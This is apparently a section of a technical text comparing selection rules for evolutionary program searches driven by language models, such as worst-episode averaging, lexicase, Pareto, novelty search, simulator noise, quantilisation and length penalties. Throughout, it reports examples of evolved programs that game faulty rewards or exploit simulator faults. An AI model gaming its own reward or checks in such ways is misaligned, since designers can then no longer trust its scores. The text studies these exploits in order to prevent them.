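Ranking candidates by their worst episodes has the best experimental support among the alternatives to keeping the highest mean. But neither this rule nor any other that uses only the same episode scores stops an exploit that works in every episode. Some of the rules below therefore add information, for example by describing each policy's behaviour or changing the simulator.

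Most searches still strongly favour high averages. The lander search in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* keeps the 16 highest-scoring policies, and a policy's chance of becoming a parent falls exponentially with its rank. The paper argues that strong selection is critical because every new program requires a call to a language model. This reasoning depends on high scorers making the best parents. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of evolving AI agents, compared the offspring of every parent in four pools. In all four, the offspring that improved most came from a parent other than the top scorer. Luck may explain part of this, because a parent's lucky score is harder to improve on.

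### Ranking by the worst episodes

Sort a policy's K episode rewards from lowest to highest, R₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ R₍K₎, and average only the lowest fraction α of them:

T(π) = (1/r) Σ R₍k₎, summed over k = 1, …, r, where r = αK

This is the ordinary mean when α = 1 and the worst episode alone when r = 1. The equivalent measure for losses is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

The two landers described earlier both have a mean of 150. With α = 0.25, the one that always lands safely still scores 150, but the one that crashes in a quarter of its episodes scores −150. The rule therefore narrows the specification gap when the designer wants crashes to count for more than they do in the mean.

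Ranking programs by the average of their worst three episodes removes most of the benefit of rare windfalls. A simulator fault that adds 5,000 points to one episode in ten barely changes that average. The rule would also have given a low rank to the Q*bert policy whose exploit failed in most of its test episodes. But it would not have caught the cache policy that kept every token, because that policy did well on almost every prompt and even its worst scores would have been excellent.

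Cui and Niu (2026), in *CVaR-RMD*, tested the rule in a search where GPT-4o wrote programs for packing bins, routing vehicles and scheduling factory jobs. They ran each search from 15 random seeds and changed only how the search ranked programs. The table shows the results averaged over the three tasks, and lower is better in every column.

| Search ranked programs by | Mean loss | Loss on worst tenth of cases | Largest loss | Failed runs |
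|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.47 | 10.03 | 15.72 | 2.3% |
| Average of the worst tenth | 6.45 | 9.50 | 14.55 | 1.4% |
| Worst case | 6.61 | 9.62 | 14.32 | 1.3% |

Selecting programs by their average over the worst tenth of cases reduced failures without raising the mean loss. Selecting by the single worst case gave slightly fewer failures but a higher mean loss. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) avoided ranking by the minimum because individual outliers could dominate selection and make it unstable.

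The rule's main weakness is the sampling gap, because the rule discards most of the data. A lander that crashes from 10% of starts has a 35% chance of completing ten episodes without a crash. Among 200 such landers, about 70 would not crash in ten episodes, and the search would have no way to separate them from safe ones. With 64 episodes each, the chance of a lander avoiding a crash falls to about 0.1%.

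Cui and Niu added 64 new cases to each surviving program's record in every generation and required 512 results before a program could enter the archive. When they ranked programs by the worst tenth of their results without accumulating them, the loss on the worst tenth of test cases rose to 10.22, higher than the 10.06 from ranking by the mean with accumulated results. A designer who switches to ranking by the worst fraction of results but keeps ten episodes per candidate could therefore get worse programs.

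### Comparing each episode with a baseline

Some starts are hard for every policy, so a low score may reflect the start more than the policy. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each candidate and an existing program on the same cases and ranked candidates by the difference in score. For a lander, the existing program could be a hand-written controller that faces the same initial pushes as each candidate.

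The main test used records of requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Requests arrive one at a time, and the program accepts or rejects each one until a batch is full or the stream ends. The existing program accepted requests in order of arrival. Claude Opus 5 wrote the alternatives, with five searches for each ranking rule. The table gives gains over the existing program on later days of data, as a percentage of that program's average value.

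| Search ranked programs by | Average gain | Streams made worse | Average gain on worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | −9.2% |
| Mean, with hard cases added (RAISE) | 35.5% | 7.4% | −8.6% |
| Cut-off for the worst 5% | 12.3% | 0.2% | +4.1% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 12.3% | under 0.01% | +6.0% |

The programs selected by mean rejected low-value requests and waited for better ones. This worked well on long streams, but short streams ended with much of the batch still empty. Programs selected by the worst 5% limited how many requests they would reject. Their average gain was less than half as large, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much the operator minds a bad stream. On two other tasks in the study, packing virtual machines and placing servers, selecting by the worst 5% improved both the average and the worst 5%.

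The RAISE row shows that finding harder cases is not enough if the search still averages over them. RAISE periodically searches for cases that defeat the current best program and adds them to the evaluation set. When Liu and colleagues tested it on packing items from unfamiliar distributions, their best setting used 1.67% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 4.78% for EoH and 1.95% for Best Fit, a simple hand-written rule. But two of their four settings did worse than Best Fit. In the Azure test, RAISE changed request values but not stream length, which was the factor that mattered. When Karimi and colleagues also added hard streams of different lengths, 10.4% of the test streams still came out worse.

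When candidates are ranked by the average of their worst 5% of differences from the baseline, any candidate with a positive score must also beat the baseline on average over all cases. Karimi and colleagues tested their final programs on about 28,000 fresh cases each and could certify a positive score, with 99% confidence, in 24 of 35 searches. One of the seven tasks had no certified program. A positive score is impossible on some tasks. For example, if a hand-written lander already performs perfectly from 10% of starts, no replacement can improve on it there, so the average of the worst 5% of differences cannot be positive.

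A worst-case score also depends on which problems the designer tests. In a further test, Karimi and colleagues selected programs by their largest shortfall from the optimum on small problems, where they could compute the optimum. On one packing task, those programs did worse than the baseline on 11% of larger problems, compared with 0.08% for programs selected by the worst 5%.

### Taking one episode at a time

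Lexicase selection compares candidates on one episode at a time, without adding their rewards together. To choose a parent, it puts the episodes in random order and keeps only the candidates that did best on the first one. It then filters those candidates the same way on the second episode, then the third, until one candidate remains or the episodes run out. If several candidates remain, it picks one at random. It draws a new episode order for each parent.

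Suppose three landers face the same four starts, with an opening push to the left in episodes 1 and 2 and to the right in episodes 3 and 4.

| Policy | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 230 | 230 | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| Left specialist | 250 | 245 | 120 | 90 | 176 |
| Right specialist | 100 | 130 | 250 | 240 | 180 |

A search that keeps the program with the highest mean reward picks Steady. Lexicase selection never picks Steady, because it is not the best in any episode and drops out at the first filter. Lexicase selection picks the left specialist if episode 1 or 2 comes first and the right specialist otherwise, so each has a 50% chance.

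This can help the search, because a language model shown both specialists might combine their rules into a lander that beats Steady everywhere. But here it also discards the only policy that always lands well. A version for continuous scores, called ε-lexicase, keeps every candidate close to the best:

keep candidate i on episode c if f_ic ≥ (best score on c) − ε_c

With a margin of 20 points, Steady passes every filter and each specialist fails two, so Steady now wins every time. The choice of margin can therefore reverse the result. *MGPO* (2026), a paper on designing proteins, sets the margin to the larger of a fixed minimum and the typical spread of the remaining candidates' scores.

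Lexicase selection limits the influence of a single extreme score. Suppose a policy triggers the 5,000-point fault in one of its ten episodes and is mediocre in the others. It has the highest mean, but lexicase selection picks it only if that episode comes first in the random order, which happens in 10% of draws. Over ten draws, it still has a 65% chance of becoming a parent at least once, so it may spread. If the exploit works in every episode, selection by average reward and lexicase selection both favour the policy.

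Lexicase selection needs no extra episodes, but the evaluator must return all K episode rewards instead of their average. It is also more sensitive to luck, because rewards from single episodes vary more than averages do. It only chooses parents, so the designer still needs another rule for choosing the final program.

*Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) cites a report by Moore and Stanton that lexicase selection outperformed earlier strategies for evolving the controllers of virtual creatures. Evidence from searches driven by language models is less direct. *SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolved prompts, choosing 80% of parents by lexicase selection and the rest at random. With two language models, it beat GEPA by 3.1 and 2.2 percentage points across 14 tasks. The systems also differed in how they edited prompts and recorded the effects, so the gain doesn't show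 how much lexicase selection contributed. *EPOCH* (2026) uses a related rule, choosing some parents for their strength on cases that few other programs handle well and others for their average performance.

### Keeping objectives separate

Pareto selection stops fuel savings from making up for crashes, because it never adds the objectives together. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The search keeps the policies that no other policy dominates, which make up the Pareto frontier.

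When safe landings and fuel use are separate objectives, a mutation that saves fuel and crashes slightly more often can join the Pareto frontier, but it cannot displace its safer parent. This narrows the specification gap because the designer no longer has to decide in advance how much fuel a crash is worth. The designer must still choose a policy from the frontier at the end, but can compare the actual trade-offs before choosing.

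A Pareto frontier also retains useless extremes. A lander that never fires its engines uses no fuel, so no policy that burns fuel can dominate it. A frontier can't account for objectives that the evaluator omits either. Keeping the hot-rolling evaluator's five reward components separate would still have left broken force limits uncounted.

Pareto selection removes fewer candidates as the number of objectives grows. If 200 candidates have independent random scores, on average about 6 are on the Pareto frontier with two objectives, 67 with five and 180 with ten. A search that treated each of ten episodes as an objective could therefore keep almost every candidate. Scores on real episodes are usually correlated, which makes the frontier smaller, but it still grows as objectives are added.

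*Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (Yoo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of choosing parents in the same OpenEvolve code. The Pareto rule treated each test case as an objective and favoured candidates that were best on many cases. The coverage rule built a small group in which each member had to solve cases that the others missed. The table gives scores on new test cases for HotpotQA, which asks questions that need several facts, and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

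| Parent selection | HotpotQA | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best program | 64.0% | 65.9% |
| MAP-Elites | 66.7% | 69.5% |
| Pareto frontier | 64.3% | 69.2% |
| Coverage | 69.3% | 70.0% |

Always choosing the best program came last on both tasks, which fits the argument for variety, but each figure comes from one search. Yoo and colleagues also varied how strongly the coverage rule favoured members that solved many otherwise unsolved cases. The rule's HotpotQA score ranged from 57.0% to 69.3% across the four settings, a wider range than the difference between the four rules. With two of those settings, coverage would have come last.

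### Keeping different behaviours

Novelty search ignores the reward and selects policies that behave unlike those it has already seen. The designer describes each policy's behaviour with a few numbers, such as where the lander touched down and how long it took. A policy's novelty is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

novelty(π) = (1/k) Σ distance(b(π), b(π_j)), summed over the k nearest neighbours

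Here b(π) is the description of policy π. Since the rule does not select for a high proxy score, it cannot over-optimise the proxy. It also does not select for good landings, so in a large space of behaviours the search may spend most of its time finding new ways to crash. Quality-diversity methods such as MAP-Elites therefore use the reward, but only to choose between policies that behave alike.

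Methods such as MAP-Elites can reduce the effects of a specification or implementation gap by keeping a policy that does the intended task alongside one that exploits the reward, as happened in one of Nilsen's grid worlds. But someone still has to know which cell contains the intended policy, because the fittest policy may be the exploit.

In searches driven by language models, researchers have mainly tested variety as a way to reach higher scores. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compared ways of choosing parents on a circle-packing problem. Always building on the best program worked well at first but soon stalled, while weighted sampling from earlier programs kept improving the results. The system also rejects new programs whose code is more than 95% similar to that of an existing program. This saves evaluations, but similar code can behave very differently, as the cache policies showed.

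Quality-diversity methods can also find more exploits than an ordinary search, because an archive with 500 cells returns 500 maxima instead of one, and each may have won through luck or a fault. Lehman describes work by Nguyen and colleagues in which one run of such a method found a varied set of images that reliably fooled a neural network trained to recognise objects. The archive of unsafe prompts in Rainbow Teaming similarly filled up with false successes.

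A designer can run a quality-diversity search before the main one to see what the evaluator will reward. Lehman suggests using these methods to stress-test robot policies and cites a study that used novelty search to probe the hidden behaviour of a robot navigation system and a car's door locks. Inspecting hundreds of cells in the search's archive takes time, but a varied list of exploits is more useful for repairing an evaluator than many copies of one.

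### Changing the simulator

If a policy relies on a fault in the simulator, changing that part of the simulator between episodes may make the exploit fail. Nick Jakobi developed this idea for robots in a 1997 paper on what he called the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis. The designer first lists the features of the real world that a policy needs and models those with a little noise. The designer then varies everything else so much from one episode to the next that a policy cannot rely on it and still score well consistently.

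For example, among the swimmers that gained energy by twitching, the fault multiplied the energy of a fast twitch by 2.7 over 100 time steps. If the simulator covers the same period in 200 steps of half the length, the factor is 1.65, and with 1,000 steps it is 1.11. Adding noise by drawing the step length at random for each episode would therefore make twitching a much less reliable way to swim, although it would still provide some free energy at every step length.

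The method addresses the implementation gap only where the designer varies the part of the simulator that the program exploits. Randomising gravity would not have helped against Feldt's braking programs, because a sufficiently violent stop would still have overflowed the stored number. It would also not affect a policy that overwrites the simulator's measurements. Noise also widens the sampling gap. If it raises the standard deviation of episode rewards from 100 to 150 points, each candidate needs 2.25 times as many episodes for the same precision. Too much noise in features that matter can make the task impossible.

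In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Koos, Mouret and Doncieux argued that the controllers with the highest simulated scores often exploit badly modelled physics, and they made agreement between simulation and reality a second objective. Their search ran a few controllers on a real robot and measured how far each one's behaviour differed from its behaviour in simulation. A statistical model then predicted this difference for controllers that had run only in simulation. The search compared candidates by Pareto dominance on simulated fitness and predicted agreement.

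They tested this on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases, the search needed only about ten physical experiments to find controllers that worked well on the real robot. Lehman points out that a simulation approximates reality as a proxy approximates true fitness, so a method for predicting transfer might also help to decide when a more accurate score is worth the effort.

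A policy can behave the same way in simulation and in reality without doing the task. A robot that stands still may do so in both, and a tall tower that scores well by falling over would also fall over in reality. Selecting for agreement between the two therefore does not narrow the specification gap. For a purely simulated task like the lander, a second simulator written by someone else could replace the robot, but the comparison would miss any fault that both simulators share.

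Nobody appears to have published a test of either method in a search where a language model writes the control programs. The tests would be simple to run, because neither method depends on how the search produces its candidates.

### Selecting less strongly

Another way to avoid extreme exploits is not to select the policy with the highest score. Jessica Taylor proposed a precise version of this, called quantilisation, in a 2016 paper. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, summarises it. The designer starts with a base distribution D of policies that are usually acceptable. A q-quantiliser ranks these policies by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to its probability under D.

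The guarantee follows in two steps. The top fraction has total probability q, so restricting the choice to it multiplies the probability of each policy there by 1/q. Every other policy gets probability zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as a bound on the probability Q(π) of choosing policy π:

Q(π) ≤ D(π)/q

Now let c(π) be the harm a policy does that the proxy fails to measure, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(π) and adding over all policies gives

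expected cost of the quantiliser = Σ Q(π)c(π) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(π)c(π) = (expected cost under D)/q

A 0.1-quantiliser picks a program at random from the top 10% of a base distribution, ranked by average episode reward. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. This bound holds whatever form the exploits take, so the designer doesn't have to know what they are.

For a language model that writes landers, the base distribution could be the programs it writes before it is given any scores. Suppose the designer asks for 200 independent programs and picks one at random from the 20 that score highest. If 1 program in 10,000 contains an exploit that lets it outscore every program without one, the chance of picking a program with the exploit is 0.1%. Picking the single best of the 200 raises that chance to about 2%. By the same argument as above, taking the best of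 N independent programs can multiply the expected harm by up to N.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The base distribution must already be fairly safe. If 1 program in 20 contains the exploit, about ten of the 200 will have it, and they will make up half of the top 20.
- The bound covers one choice. If a controller quantilised each of 100 successive actions with q = 0.1, the same argument would allow the cost to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. MIRI notes that quantilisers can behave badly in repeated games.
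- The candidates must come from the base distribution. An evolutionary search breeds from its high scorers, so later programs come from a different distribution, and the bound no longer applies.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick will probably be fine even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. It then asks where a trusted distribution would come from, which is not obvious for evolved programs.

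Carey tested quantilisers on three control tasks with deliberately faulty proxy rewards. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the goal. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The base distribution was human demonstrations, and each quantiliser learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

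The quantilisers achieved more true reward than reinforcement learners that maximised the proxy in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation of *all* the demonstrations only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only in Video Pinball. That guarantee is for the worst case and applies to an ideal quantiliser, while Carey's learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

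The loss in performance could be large. A quantiliser limited to the language model's first attempts would give up most of the improvement that Farmer's lander searches made after their first generation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes limited optimisation as a safeguard for advanced AI systems that is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts good plans as much as bad ones. Lehman suggested in 2019 that evolutionary search could adopt methods of this kind, but there seems to be no published test of them in language-model-driven program search.

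Stopping the search early, discussed in an earlier section, also limits optimisation and gives up reward, but it lets the search breed from good programs until it stops.

### Preferring shorter programs

Many searches favour short programs, either by subtracting a length penalty from fitness or by using length to break ties. FunSearch favours shorter programs among those with identical scores. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2026) cites Lexi2, which combines a preference for smaller programs with lexicase selection.

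Preferring shorter programs helps most against memorisation. A program that stores a separate answer for each test case gets longer with every case, whereas a general rule does not. A lander with a separate threshold for each of ten seeds needs more code than one with a single braking rule. The preference therefore reduces the part of the sampling gap that comes from fitting particular seeds, but it does not help when a short program scores well because its episodes happened to be easy. Short programs are also easier to read, which makes other faults easier to find.

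A preference for shorter programs favours the exploit when the exploit is shorter than the intended program. GenProg's exploit, which returned an empty list, was much shorter than a sorting algorithm. The faulty cache policy was five characters shorter than the correct version, so a length penalty would have given it a further small advantage. A lander policy that always does nothing needs only one line. If the length penalty is large enough, that policy can score higher than one that lands, and the penalty then creates a new specification gap.

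Breaking ties by length is safer, because a shorter program cannot win with a lower score. Ma and colleagues use an intermediate rule. A new prompt must first beat its parent on a small set of examples, and it can then enter the archive just for being shorter. Their final prompts were less than a fifth as long as GEPA's and scored higher on new questions. Shorter prompts therefore need not perform worse, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of preferring them, and the result may not apply to control programs.

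### The rules side by side

A designer can combine several of these rules, for example by choosing parents with lexicase selection and choosing the final policy by its reward in its worst episodes. The table shows the extra computation relative to a search that keeps the programs with the highest mean episode reward.

| Rule | Gap addressed | Extra cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst fraction | Specification, when the mean hides rare failures; rare windfalls from simulator faults | Many more episodes per candidate, and often a lower mean | Exploits that work in every episode; lucky records when episodes are few |
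| Lexicase selection | Specification, by preserving specialists; limits single extreme scores | Almost none beyond storing every episode's reward | Can discard a steady all-rounder; sensitive to luck in single episodes |
| Pareto selection | Specification, when the weights between objectives are uncertain | Separate measurements and a final choice by the designer | Protects useless extremes; selects weakly with many objectives |
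| Novelty search and MAP-Elites | Specification and implementation, by keeping alternatives to an exploit | A description of behaviour, more candidates and inspection of the archive | Can collect many exploits; the fittest policy may still be one |
| Simulator noise | Implementation | More episodes, and a judgement about what to vary | Faults that the noise does not disturb |
| Agreement with reality | Implementation | Some tests on a real robot or a second simulator | Policies that do the wrong thing in both worlds |
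| Quantilisation | Specification and implementation | Much of the improvement from further search | An unsafe base distribution; repeated choices |
| Preference for short programs | Sampling, when programs memorise test cases | Almost none, unless the task needs long programs | Exploits that are shorter than honest solutions |
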